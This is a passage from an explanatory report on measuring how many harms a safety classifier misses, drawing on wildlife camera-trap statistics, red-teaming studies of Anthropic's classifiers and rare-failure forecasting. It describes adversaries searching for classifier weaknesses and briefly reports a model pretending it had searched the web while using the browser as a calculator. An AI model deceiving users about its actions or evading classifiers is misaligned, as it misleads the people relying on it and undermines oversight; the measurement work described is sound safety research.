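If the detector counts 10,000 birds in a season and the true count on the checked days averages 0.7 times the detector's count, the estimate is 7,000 birds. The method needs a detector count above zero wherever there might be birds, so the researchers suggest adding a small amount to every count.

*DISCount* needed about a third as many samples as random sampling to get the error down to 20%. Perez and colleagues report a larger reduction in labelling effort, by a factor of 9 for birds and 12 for buildings, because they estimate that checking a detector's output takes 26% as long as labelling an image from scratch. Safety reviewers might not save time this way, since they may have to read the whole conversation in either case.

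In the bird study, the researchers' 95% confidence intervals contained the true count at most about 80% of the time. The "true" counts may also leave out roosts that the detector missed completely, because people produced those counts by screening and correcting the detector's output.

Score bands and importance sampling can also be used together. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) divides records into groups, then gives each record in a group its own chance of review. One test used 342,035 records from a company's classifier, which was wrong about 0.44% of them. A random sample of 500 would contain only about two errors. The table shows how efficient 500 labels were compared with random sampling, measured by the average squared error of the estimate.

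| Method | Efficiency relative to random sampling |
|---|---|
| Groups only | 2.6 |
| Importance sampling only | 4.2 |
| Both | 6.3 |

With the two methods combined, 500 labels were about as informative as 3,200 random ones, but with 2,500 labels, importance sampling alone did slightly better. On a small breast cancer dataset, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling, apparently because the scores were a poor guide to the errors. Adding groups corrected this. These tests estimated the rate of all errors, including false alarms, so the gains for misses alone could differ.

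### How platforms measure the harm they miss

Large platforms use the same kind of sampling to estimate how much harmful content gets past their systems. Meta's *Prevalence* describes how reviewers label a sample of content views on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta uses to estimate the share of all views that showed violating content. For some types of violation, Meta samples more heavily where violations are more likely. For very rare types, such as terrorist propaganda, the sample often contains too few violations for a precise estimate, so Meta gives only an upper limit.

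Meta publishes precision separately, and its *Precision* explains that the figure comes from a sample of content the company acted on. That sample can show how often removals were wrong, but only the sample of views can reveal content that Meta failed to remove.

YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate, the estimated share of views that go to videos breaking its rules. Reviewers judge a sample of viewed videos to produce the estimate. The measure leaves out spam, as well as livestreams that don't later become ordinary videos. YouTube gives a 95% confidence interval, which it notes does not account for reviewers' mistakes.

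Prevalence divides the missed harm by everything people viewed, whereas a false-negative rate divides it by all the harm there was. If 0.15% of views show violating content, the platform could be catching half of a small amount of it or 99% of a much larger amount. Prevalence also falls if people post harmful content less often. In a pilot without blocking, the harms the classifier would have caught stay in the traffic, so the tester can count them too and estimate the false-negative rate.

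Changes in labelling can also look like changes in harm. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work. On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16%, which Meta attributes to changes in its detection technology. YouTube reports that stricter rules on online gambling slightly raised its violative view rate in 2025.

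Both companies also write the rules and decide what breaks them. When YouTube introduced its measure, the NZ Herald pointed out that the rate could fall if YouTube judged fewer videos to be violations. At that point no one had independently audited the data, although YouTube did not rule out an audit. A safety team's estimate of its own misses has the same weakness unless outsiders relabel some of the sample.

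Pinterest uses importance sampling daily, drawing 10,000 to 100,000 items per policy area. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which chooses content by its number of views and its risk score. In three policy areas, the share of violations in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high as with sampling by views alone. A large language model labels the items, with human checks.

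Pinterest's dashboards also show an effective sample size, which here measures the precision lost to unequal weights:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

If 999 reviewed items have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 1,000, the effective sample size is about 4. A team that reported only that it had reviewed 1,000 items would make its estimate look much more precise than it is.

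Dobi and colleagues give a correction for labelling errors as well:

corrected prevalence = (measured prevalence − labeller's false-positive rate) ÷ (labeller's recall − labeller's false-positive rate)

If the labeller marks 0.3% of items as violations, catches 90% of violations and wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless items, the corrected prevalence is 0.22%. If its false-positive rate were 0.3% instead, the corrected prevalence would be zero. The corrected prevalence of a rare harm therefore depends heavily on the labeller's false-positive rate, which is hard to measure. Pinterest prefers to publish the uncorrected figure and monitor the labeller's error rates separately.

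Pinterest's labelling model is separate from the models that enforce its rules. This separation matters for safety classifiers too, because if the labeller and the classifier both failed to recognise the same coded language, the labeller would mark the classifier's misses as harmless. But using a model as the labeller reduces how much harmful or private material people have to read. Meta's prevalence measure leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct. Conversations with AI models, however, are mostly private, so a safety team can't sample its traffic without a person or a model reading the conversations of people who did nothing wrong.

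### Comparing two detectors

Reviewers may open thousands of low-score records without finding a positive. Another way to estimate misses is to compare the cases the classifier found with those from a second source, such as user reports, an investigations team or a classifier trained on different data. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check what share of a second catch has marks. With camera traps, they need to recognise individual animals in the pictures.

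Suppose detector A finds 60 harms and detector B finds 50, with 40 harms found by both. A found 40 of B's 50, or 80%. If B's cases are a fair sample of all harms, A's recall for all harms is also about 80%. Since A found 60, the total must be about 60 ÷ 0.8 = 75. The general formula is

estimated total = found by A × found by B ÷ found by both

The two detectors found 70 different harms between them (60 + 50 − 40), so about five escaped both.

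The calculation assumes that the detectors miss cases independently. Suppose there are another 25 harms that neither detector can recognise, perhaps because they use coded vocabulary. None of the three counts changes, so the estimate is still 75 harms and a recall of 80% for A, when there are actually 100 harms and A's recall is 60%. The exact 95% confidence interval for A's recall, based on 40 out of 50, is 66% to 90%. It excludes the true recall because it accounts for chance but not for harms that neither detector can recognise.

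The estimated recall can be too high even when each detector has some chance of finding every harm. Suppose there are 50 easy cases, of which each detector finds 90%, and 50 hard ones, of which each finds 10%, and the detectors work independently within each group. On average, each detector finds 50 harms, and 41 are found by both. The estimated total is then 50 × 50 ÷ 41, or about 61, instead of 100, and the estimated recall is 82% instead of 50%. Calculating the totals separately for easy and hard cases would give the correct figure of 50 for each. But the tester would have to be able to tell the groups apart, and because both detectors find the same hard case only half a time per test on average, an estimate for the hard group from actual data would be almost useless.

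The estimated total will instead be too high if the detectors specialise in different cases. If A works mainly in English and B mainly in Indonesian, for example, few harms will appear on both lists. The estimate will also be too high if the tester fails to match two reports of the same harm, which can happen when users report whole conversations and the classifier flags single messages. If the tester recognises only 32 of the 40 matches in the first example, the estimated total rises from 75 to 94.

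The second detector should therefore work as differently from the first as possible. The closed-circuit television beside the Scottish woodland path was a good second detector because it did not depend on the camera trap's heat sensor. Two guard models trained on the same public prompts would be a poor pair. User reports rely on different evidence from a classifier's score, but a user who asks an AI model for help with a crime has no reason to report the conversation.

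Human reviewers also make mistakes when they serve as a second detector. *Robust ecological analysis of camera trap data* (Whytock, Świeżewski and colleagues, 2021) shows a picture so dark that experts labelled it empty. The study's classifier labelled it a red duiker, a small antelope, and brightening the picture showed that the classifier was right. But people and classifiers often fail on the same cases, as the small and hidden animals in Ontario suggest.

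A thorough review of a random sample of all records is the only second detector certain to select cases independently of the classifier. But when harms are rare, reviewers must read many records to find each one. Capture–recapture requires less reviewing, and its estimate is most useful as a warning. If two similar detectors share few confirmed cases even after careful matching, there are probably many harms that both missed. A large overlap is much weaker evidence that there are few such harms.

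### Repeated visits to the same site

Biologists often want to know whether a species lives at a site. If a camera trap there takes no pictures of the species, the animal could be absent or the camera could have failed to record it. Occupancy models separate these possibilities by dividing the survey into repeated visits, which for a camera trap can be successive days or weeks.

The model has two parts. A site is occupied with probability ψ. If it is occupied, each visit detects the species with probability p, and if it isn't, no visit does. The chance of no detections in J visits is

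P(no detections) = (1 − ψ) + ψ × (1 − p)ᴶ

The first term covers the empty sites, and the second covers the occupied sites where every visit missed the species. If p is 30%, five visits to an occupied site will all miss the species 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

The model can estimate p because sites with at least one detection also have visits without any. Suppose 60 of 100 sites are occupied and p is 30%. Five visits to each site would be expected to give 90 detections, spread over about 50 sites, so each of these sites has an average of 1.8 detections. Dividing 1.8 by five visits gives 36%, which is too high because it leaves out the ten occupied sites without any detections. The model corrects for this by finding the value of p that would give an average of 1.8 detections among sites with at least one:

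5p ÷ (1 − (1 − p)⁵) = 1.8, so p is about 0.3

It then estimates that the 50 sites with detections are about 83% of the occupied sites, so the estimated total is 60.

Whytock and colleagues tested whether such a model gives the same results with a classifier's labels as with an expert's. Their classifier covered 26 species or groups of Central African mammals and birds. The test used 23,868 images from 227 cameras in Gabon that had supplied no training images. They treated each five-day period as a visit and let the chance of detection vary with elevation and date. For four species, they compared the two sets of estimates of the chance that the species occupied each camera site.

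The table shows how well the two sets of estimates agreed when the researchers discarded labels with a confidence below 90%. Perfect agreement would give a slope of 1 and an R² of 1. Precision and recall are for labels with a confidence of at least 70%.

| Species | Precision | Recall | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 92.8% | 96.0% | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| African golden cat | 96.0% | 78.0% | 0.79 | 0.82 |
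| Forest elephant | 91.9% | 98.4% | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Chimpanzee | 83.5% | 88.4% | 0.31 | 0.096 |

The estimates agreed well for three species but hardly at all for chimpanzees. Recall does not explain the difference, because the classifier had higher recall for chimpanzees than for golden cats. Whytock and colleagues suggest that the classifier often missed chimpanzees, and discarding uncertain labels would have added to the misses. Agreement was much stronger when they compared the two sets of labels only on images that passed the confidence threshold.

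False alarms may also have contributed, since chimpanzees had the lowest precision of the four. A basic occupancy model allows for misses but treats every detection as true, so one wrong label can make an empty site count as occupied.

Haucke, Harrell and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys*, address this by treating an unreviewed score as evidence rather than a detection. A high score raises the odds that the species was there that day, and once a person has checked the images, their label replaces the score. The method, ACORN, then chooses for review the days whose labels should most reduce uncertainty about occupancy and the factors that affect it.

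Researchers tested ACORN on the 25 most common species in a public camera-trap collection. It needed a median of 50 reviews, each covering one camera for one day, to bring the average occupancy estimate within five percentage points of the result from fully labelled data. Reviewing the highest scores first took 125 reviews, and reviewing at random without the scores took 825. The researchers estimated that ACORN reduced the work from 125 hours to 3.5 hours per species. They left out the rarest species, so this reduction may not carry over to rare harms. ACORN is also designed to select an unrepresentative set of days, so a tester could not use the share of misses in that set as the classifier's false-negative rate.

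One of their side results was that, for most species, days labelled as having no animal had higher scores at sites where the species was known to occur than at sites without any detections. Labelling errors were part of the reason. A safety team might likewise find more misses by reviewing the unflagged conversations of accounts with a confirmed harm, though this would give a biased estimate of recall.

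An occupancy model for a safety classifier could treat accounts as sites and weeks as visits, though this is an inference from the wildlife work, and the assumptions are harder to meet here. The basic model assumes that a site stays occupied throughout the survey, but a person may misuse an AI model once and never again. A ban after the first alarm would end the visits, so the data have to come from a pilot without enforcement. The occupancy model would also count accounts as harmless if their users always wrote in language the classifier can't recognise, because their chance of detection would be zero.

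False alarms would be a bigger problem than in chimpanzee surveys. They accumulate over weeks, as they do over the messages in a conversation. If each harmless account had a 0.5% chance of a false alarm per week, almost 25,000 out of a million would have at least one in five weeks, and these could far outnumber the harmful accounts. Reviewers would have to confirm the alarms before the tester fitted a basic occupancy model to them.

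## Testing with staged and synthetic cases

Before launch there is no live traffic to sample, and the harm a classifier is meant to catch may never have happened. Testers therefore create their own positive cases by acting them out, simulating them or generating them. They know where each of these cases is, so they can see every one the classifier misses. It is harder to know whether these cases are as difficult to catch as real ones.

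### Stand-ins for animals

Biologists often test camera traps on people. In *A simple framework for maximizing camera trap detections using experimental trials*, DeWitt and Cocksedge (2023) had people imitate animals in a grassy field in Ontario. A crawling person stood in for a fox or lynx, a person walking hunched over for a wolf or deer, and two people side by side for a moose. The researchers ran ten trials for every combination of stand-in, camera model, camera height, aim and distance, for a total of 3,780 trials.

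Between 4 and 12 metres away, the cameras detected the crawling person about as often as the larger stand-ins. At 2 metres the chance of detection was 17 to 24 percentage points lower, and at 15 metres about 10 points lower. Wild foxes would rarely pass often enough at each distance for this comparison. But a crawling person has the same body mass as a walking one and gives off far more heat than a fox, so the trials probably overstate how often the cameras would detect foxes. DeWitt and Cocksedge accept that stand-ins "cannot fully replace target species".

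McIntyre, Majelantle and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying imperfect camera-trap detection probabilities*, tested 35 cameras with a remote-controlled soft toy shaped like an animal. The cameras detected the toy more often when its surface temperature differed more from the air temperature. Detection rates varied substantially between cameras even though all were the same model, so the researchers recommend calibrating each camera before use.

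Captive animals have the right size and temperature, and they move like animals. *Optimising Camera Traps for Monitoring Small Mammals* describes pens under continuous video, as in the captive otter trial. The footage showed that animals running at high speed, usually stoats, often triggered a camera but were gone before it took the picture, which a test with a person crawling past would not have revealed.

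### Computer-generated animals

Some species are too rare to film even in a pen. In *Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes*, Beery, Liu and colleagues (2019) used video-game software to make pictures of a scarce animal. They added simulated deer to the Caltech training set, which had only 44 deer among 13,553 images, and then tested the classifier on real pictures from new sites, including about 6,000 of deer.

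Adding 120 simulated images lowered the error rate for deer at new sites by 28%, and adding 100,000 lowered it by 39%. Adding 1.4 million lowered it by 88%, but errors on other species rose by 13% because the classifier had become biased toward predicting deer. The best mixture combined simulated deer with cut-outs of the 44 real ones pasted onto empty backgrounds. It reduced the error rate by 54%, to 36%, which implies that the original classifier misclassified about 78% of the deer. Varying the pose, lighting and animal model together worked best, and adding night scenes helped most.

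These simulated deer were training data, and they are poorly suited to testing because they formed a cluster almost entirely separate from real deer in the classifier's internal features. A classifier could have high recall on simulated deer and still miss many real ones. *Image-to-Image Translation of Synthetic Samples for Rare Classes* (2021) measured the gap between simulated and real deer in colour, texture and internal features. *Domain Adaptation for Rare Classes Augmented with Synthetic Samples* (2021) describes a way to narrow the gap, which improved accuracy on real deer.

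Recent projects also generate images mainly for training. *Visual-textual Dermatoglyphic Animal Biometrics* (2025) describes 24,000 pictures of virtual tigers, each with its own stripe pattern, on backgrounds from real camera traps. *Generating Synthetic Wildlife Health Data from Camera Trap Imagery* (2026) applies the idea to animals with hair loss or in poor condition. For *Lacking Data?* (2025), researchers generated aerial views of muskoxen and picked the 160 most realistic by hand. Choosing test images this way could make a test too easy, because people may reject pictures in which the animal is hard to see.

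### Anthropic's three tests

Positive test cases for a safety classifier come from several sources. Experts can write accurate cases, but they work slowly and use expert vocabulary. A language model can generate thousands in an hour, though they may all sound alike. Past incidents are real, but they include only the harms that somebody noticed. Companies also pay red-teamers, people who try to get harmful answers past the safeguards.

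In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used several of these sources to test Anthropic's classifiers. The name comes from the "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content that a language model uses to generate training examples.

| Test | Cases | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated attempts | 5,681 attempts to obtain chemical-weapons information | Success fell from 86% to under 5% | Misses on these attempts |
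| Paid red-teaming | 183 active participants, about 4,720 hours | No report answered all ten target questions | How hard the system is to defeat |
| Ordinary traffic | 5,000 conversations | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points | Mostly false alarms |

Only the first result can be read as a false-negative rate, because only that test had a known set of positives. The researchers disguised ten forbidden questions in ways absent from the training data. They discarded attempts that failed to get a harmful answer even from a model without safety training, since those attempts were not true positives.

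The rate covers the main model and the classifiers together. The main model refused 14% of the attempts without any classifier, so the classifiers had to stop the other 86%. If fewer than 5% of all attempts succeeded, the classifiers missed fewer than about 6% of these (5 ÷ 86). The rate is also less precise than 5,681 attempts would suggest, because each attempt asks one of the same ten questions. Sharma and colleagues chose the alarm thresholds partly by testing them on the jailbreak dataset that includes these attempts, which may have made the rate look slightly better.

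For the red-teaming, Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a report that answered ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The participants submitted 113 reports. Nine answered more than six questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give, but none answered all ten. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question and four answered the hardest, so the choice of questions strongly affects the result.

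These counts don't give a false-negative rate, because the participants decided how many attempts to make and which to report. Many attempts also weren't positives. When the researchers replayed a sample, only 16% succeeded on a model without safety training, probably because participants had changed the questions to get past the safeguards. With ordinary safety training 14% succeeded, and with the classifiers 0.5% did. The miss rate is therefore 0.5% of all attempts, but about 3.6% of those the model would have answered without the classifiers.

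The red-teamed system was also a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The 0.38-point increase in refusals was measured on a later system, so the study did not show that one system could both resist red-teaming and refuse little ordinary traffic. The traffic sample was also too small to measure how often the classifier misses a rare harm.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested both properties on one system, the version that refused 0.05% of real traffic. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours and made 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of the target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on an earlier system. The rate per attempt fell by almost three-quarters, but if the two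 systems were equally vulnerable, a result this favourable to the new one would still happen about 15% of the time, assuming the vulnerabilities are independent.

Cunningham and colleagues also built a fixed test from about 7,000 exchanges by red-teamers whose work was not used in training. Their best activation probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. This false-negative rate is for past attacks, and it may be too low because an attack counted as stopped if the probe raised an alarm at any point in the answer.

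### Checking whether made cases are realistic

If the tester has even a few real positives, the simplest check is to compare their scores with those of the made cases. Suppose eight real cases all score below the median of the made cases. If both kinds were equally easy, this would happen only 0.4% of the time (0.5⁸), so the made cases are probably too easy. The real cases must not be limited to those the classifier caught, because those have high scores by definition.

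A second check is to see whether another model can tell staged or synthetic cases from real ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records came from tests or from real use. It labelled 99–100% of conventional test records as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. The tests were recognisable by their exam-style questions and other obvious features of their format.

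The OpenAI researchers also built simulated coding sessions, paired each with a real one, and had a model pick the real session. At first, the model chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% after the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the code and other context. A rate of 50% would mean the model could not tell the sessions apart.

The tester can also check whether staged or synthetic cases rank several classifiers in the same order as real cases do. Most of the evidence on rankings comes from tests of language models, not safety classifiers, and it is mixed. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) found that one generator's questions ranked models much as human-written questions did, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Another generator's questions reached only 0.74 and made the models look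 too capable. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compared five language models and found that some synthetic tests reversed their order.

Selected real cases can also mislead. Williams and colleagues examined prompts that OpenAI had collected because they had made earlier models misbehave. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common in a new model, these prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Using the new model to replay an ordinary sample of past conversations predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time.

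A staged or synthetic test set can rank systems correctly but misjudge how well they perform. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had language models write new versions of two reading tests. The new questions were often valid but were easier for other models than the human-written ones. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, found a similar gap with probes that monitor conversations. The table shows the AUC of a probe trained on one kind of case and tested on other kinds.

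| What the probe looks for | Generated cases | Cases from existing datasets |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Replies harmful to a person | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Replies that follow the user's instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The probes rank in the same order in both columns, but every probe looks better at handling unfamiliar kinds on the generated cases. This may be because cases from one generator resemble each other even when their subjects differ.

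This is also why the generator that produced the training data should not produce the test. A classifier may learn phrases the generator often uses and catch any test case that contains them. The tester should use a different model, different instructions and different source examples, and remove near-duplicates. But changing the generator is not enough if the list of kinds is incomplete. Checkervarty used four generators and found that the generator, the probe's underlying model and the level of detail in the prompt together explained under 10% of the variation in how many training examples a probe needed, while the subject being monitored and the kind of conversation explained 42–45%.

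### Recall for each type, but not how common it is

Walking past a camera trap a hundred times shows how often it triggers on a walker, but not how often people normally walk there. Similarly, testers can use staged or synthetic cases to estimate a classifier's recall for a type of harm if the cases closely resemble it, but not to estimate how common that harm is, because the testers chose how many cases to make.

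The overall recall depends on the mix:

overall recall = sum of (share of harms of each type × recall for that type)

Suppose a classifier catches 95% of blatant requests and 60% of partial ones. If 90% of real harms are blatant, its overall recall is 91.5%, but if only 30% are, it is 70.5%. A tester who doesn't know the real mix should report the two recalls separately.

The same applies to estimates of how often an AI model fails. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviours, such as extremely long answers, under a defined distribution of artificial prompts. Their estimates varied substantially when they changed the distribution, and they warn against treating the estimates as rates in real use. They also point out that automated red-teaming finds failures without showing how probable those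 failures are.

### People who study the classifier

The main limit of the comparison with wildlife is that animals may avoid cameras, but only people study a classifier to get past it. A false-negative rate averages over the test cases, whereas an opponent looks for cases the classifier misses.

Suppose a classifier has 99% recall on natural cases. If someone makes 300 different attempts and each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Someone who learns from each failure may need far fewer attempts. Once an attempt works, the person can repeat it, and the classifier's recall on that person's attempts may then be close to zero. Average recall on natural cases therefore doesn't guarantee any minimum recall against a determined opponent.

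Ziegler and colleagues' classifiers missed very few injuries in a random sample, but people who searched for misses soon found them. Red-teaming results also depend on who takes part. No participant in Anthropic's paid programme found an attack that made an intermediate version of the 2026 system answer every question in detail, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

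A red-team report should therefore state how many people took part, their skills, their tools, the hours they spent and what they knew about the system. Some conditions make a test harsher than real use. Anthropic told its participants which answers had passed, but a real attacker without expertise would not know this. A live system may also ban an account after repeated alarms. Other conditions make a test milder, because a real attacker may have stronger motives and more time.

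One reply is that many serious harms involve people who are not trying to evade a classifier, such as most people who write about suicide in metaphors, or most customers whose AI agents delete the wrong files. For these harms, recall on natural cases is the right measure.

There is good evidence that AI models misbehave in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and found that in about 35 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They call this calculator hacking. But this evidence doesn't show what share of the people who misuse AI models try to avoid detection, which nobody seems to have measured. That share probably differs between harms, so even if ordinary recall is enough for accidents, a team can't assume it is enough for weapons or organised fraud.

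### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Even when no one is trying to make a model fail, a failure too rare to appear in a test can appear after launch, when people send the model billions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate this risk from a small test that found no failures.

A language model can give different answers to the same request. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a request produces a particular bad answer its elicitation probability. If a model refuses a request 999 times out of 1,000 and gives the bad answer once, that probability is 0.1%, and a single trial would usually miss it. Most of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, so their method predicts how high those probabilities will be in a larger set of requests than the one tested.

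It first converts each elicitation probability p to a score:

score = −log(−log p)

Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a score falls roughly in a straight line. If a share 1/n of requests score above some level, then

log(1/n) = a × score + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. In the invented example below, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 requests, and the rest are predictions from the line.

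| Riskiest request in | Elicitation probability | Written as a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10⁻³ |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.56% | 10⁻²·²⁵ |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.1% | 10⁻¹·⁶⁹ |

The exponent shrinks by a quarter between the first two rows, from 4 to 3. If the line is straight, the exponent shrinks by a quarter again with every further tenfold increase.

Small risks also add up across requests:

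chance of at least one bad answer = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

With 100,000 requests that each have a probability of only 0.001%, the chance is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on machine-written requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest, was too low 72% of the time. Most of these tests tracked the probability of one exact sentence, which takes less compute to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer.

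They also tested harmless uses by giving a model 100,000 different job descriptions and asking it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. The method's average error in the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The method can therefore be used for more than hostile requests, although a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does in real work.

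The forecasts assume that test requests come from the same distribution as requests after launch, and that users don't adapt to the model. They also assume that the straight line continues beyond the test, which Jones and colleagues checked only up to about a thousandfold increase. The line is fitted to only ten points, so one unusual request can move the forecast considerably.

Measuring elicitation probabilities can require thousands of answers to each request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces that number with importance sampling. The researchers altered the model to make harmful answers more common, then corrected their estimates for the change. They could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, although 500 answers from the unaltered model would usually contain no harmful ones.

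A tester could apply the method to a safety classifier by measuring the chance that each request produces a harmful answer without raising an alarm. This would forecast misses by the whole system, but Jones and colleagues did not test this extension. The requests would have to come from real use or a close imitation of it, and the forecast would not cover someone who searches for the classifier's weaknesses.

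## Setting the alarm threshold and checking it after launch

Every recall figure applies to one threshold, the score above which the classifier raises an alarm, so someone has to choose that threshold before launch. The choice depends on how bad each kind of error is and how many alarms people can review. After launch, the team has to keep checking the threshold because the traffic changes.

### The cost of each error

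Suppose a record has a probability p of being harmful, a false alarm costs C_FP and a miss costs C_FN. If the classifier raises an alarm, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it doesn't, the expected cost is p × C_FN. An alarm is the cheaper choice when

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If reviewing a false alarm costs £5 and a miss costs £50,000, the classifier should raise an alarm whenever p, the estimated probability of harm, is above 5 ÷ 50,005, or about 1 in 10,000.

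This assumes that every true alarm prevents the harm. If reviewers recognise only 80% of real harms, a true alarm saves £40,000 on average, and the threshold rises to about 1 in 8,000. The rule also works only with probabilities corrected for how rare harm is in live traffic. In the earlier example, that correction lowered a record's probability of harm from 90% to 0.09%, which is still about nine times the original threshold of 1 in 10,000.

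In the million-record example, one record in 10,000 is harmful. Reviewing every record would cost £5 million and prevent 100 harms costing £5 million in total, so the team would break even without any classifier. But the reviews would take almost 17,000 hours at one minute each. Few teams have that many reviewers, so reviewing capacity usually determines the threshold. If the team can review 5,000 of the million records, it should set the threshold at the 5,000th highest score.

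A team can still use the cost rule to see how much its limited review capacity costs. Suppose one in every 200 of the lowest-scoring records it reviews contains a harm. Finding each of those harms costs £1,000 in reviews and saves £50,000. The records just below the threshold probably contain harms almost as often, so the team should hire more reviewers.

### Recall at a low false-positive rate

Reviewers can handle only so many alarms, so a tester should compare classifiers at a false-positive rate that keeps alarms within that limit. AUC alone doesn't allow this because it averages recall over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%, most of which would produce far too many alarms.

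The two invented classifiers below both have an AUC of 0.95. Classifier A gives 90% of harmful records a higher score than any harmless one, but the other 10% have the same spread of scores as harmless records. Classifier B's scores for harmful and harmless records form two overlapping bell curves.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per million records | Recall, classifier A | Recall, classifier B |
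|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 90.0% | 22% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 90.1% | 50% |
| 5% | about 50,000 | 90.5% | 75% |

B has the higher recall only at false-positive rates above about 17%, where a million records would produce more than 170,000 false alarms.

Measuring a low false-positive rate takes many harmless records. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, used GPT-4o-mini as a second check on prompts that an automated attack had altered to fool another classifier. GPT-4o-mini flagged 41 of the 49 altered prompts and 7 of 1,000 harmless ones. The measured false-positive rate is 0.7%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 1.4%, or from 3,000 to 14,000 false alarms per million harmless records. Harmless records are usually easy to collect, so a tester can use 100,000 of them to narrow this interval.

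### One threshold at many sites

A threshold that works for one customer may miss many more harms for another. Suppose the scores of harmful records average 0.80 for the first customer and 0.65 for the second, and each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15. A threshold of 0.5 misses about 2% of harms for the first customer and 16% for the second. To miss only 2% for the second customer, the team would have to lower that customer's threshold to 0.35, which would cause more false alarms there.

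The wildlife alerting system in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* lets each project choose a minimum confidence for each species, with a default of 0.50. If the confidence scores are accurate probabilities, 0.50 is the right threshold only when a false alert does as much harm as a missed detection, which seems unlikely for a rhinoceros or a poacher.

Its developer tested the models on 31,131 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, none of which came from the training sites. At a detector threshold of 0.25, a two-stage pipeline that uses MegaDetector missed the animal in 0.9% of images from Malawi and 2.0% of those from Kenya. At the same threshold, a single-stage model, which finds and names animals in one step, found no animal in 23% of all the images. The same threshold can therefore produce very different miss rates on different models.

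SpeciesNet detected an animal in 98% of the images, but in 32% of the images its label was correct and too general to trigger an alert, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo. SpeciesNet has a separate threshold for when to fall back on a broad label, and relaxing it would produce more alerts but also more wrong names. The developer has not yet measured how recall for each species changes with the alert threshold.

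### Searching for rats on islands

Missing one animal can be expensive when biologists are guarding an island against rats. Removing black rats from Anacapa Island in California cost $1.8 million by 2002, or over $3 million in 2024 prices. In an interview in *Technical Difficulties* (Warren, 2021), Sara Beery, one of MegaDetector's developers, recommends a lower threshold for this kind of search, even though people then have to check more false alarms.

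On nearby Santa Cruz Island, which has no established rats, wireless cameras send pictures to MegaDetector and then to a local classifier. In *Real-time island biosecurity surveillance*, Brenner, Rindlaub and colleagues (2025) report that biologists check every picture labelled "rodent" within 24 hours, while staff and volunteers check the others when they have time. Reviewers may therefore still find a rat that the system misses, but perhaps too late to respond quickly.

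The two models missed 1,339 of the 20,219 image sequences that contained a rodent, a false-negative rate of 6.6%, and gave only 37 false rodent alarms. But the rodents in these sequences were native mice, so for a reviewer looking for rats, all 18,917 rodent alarms were false. The 36-to-1 ratio of misses to false alarms is therefore a poor guide to how far the threshold can be lowered without giving reviewers too much work.

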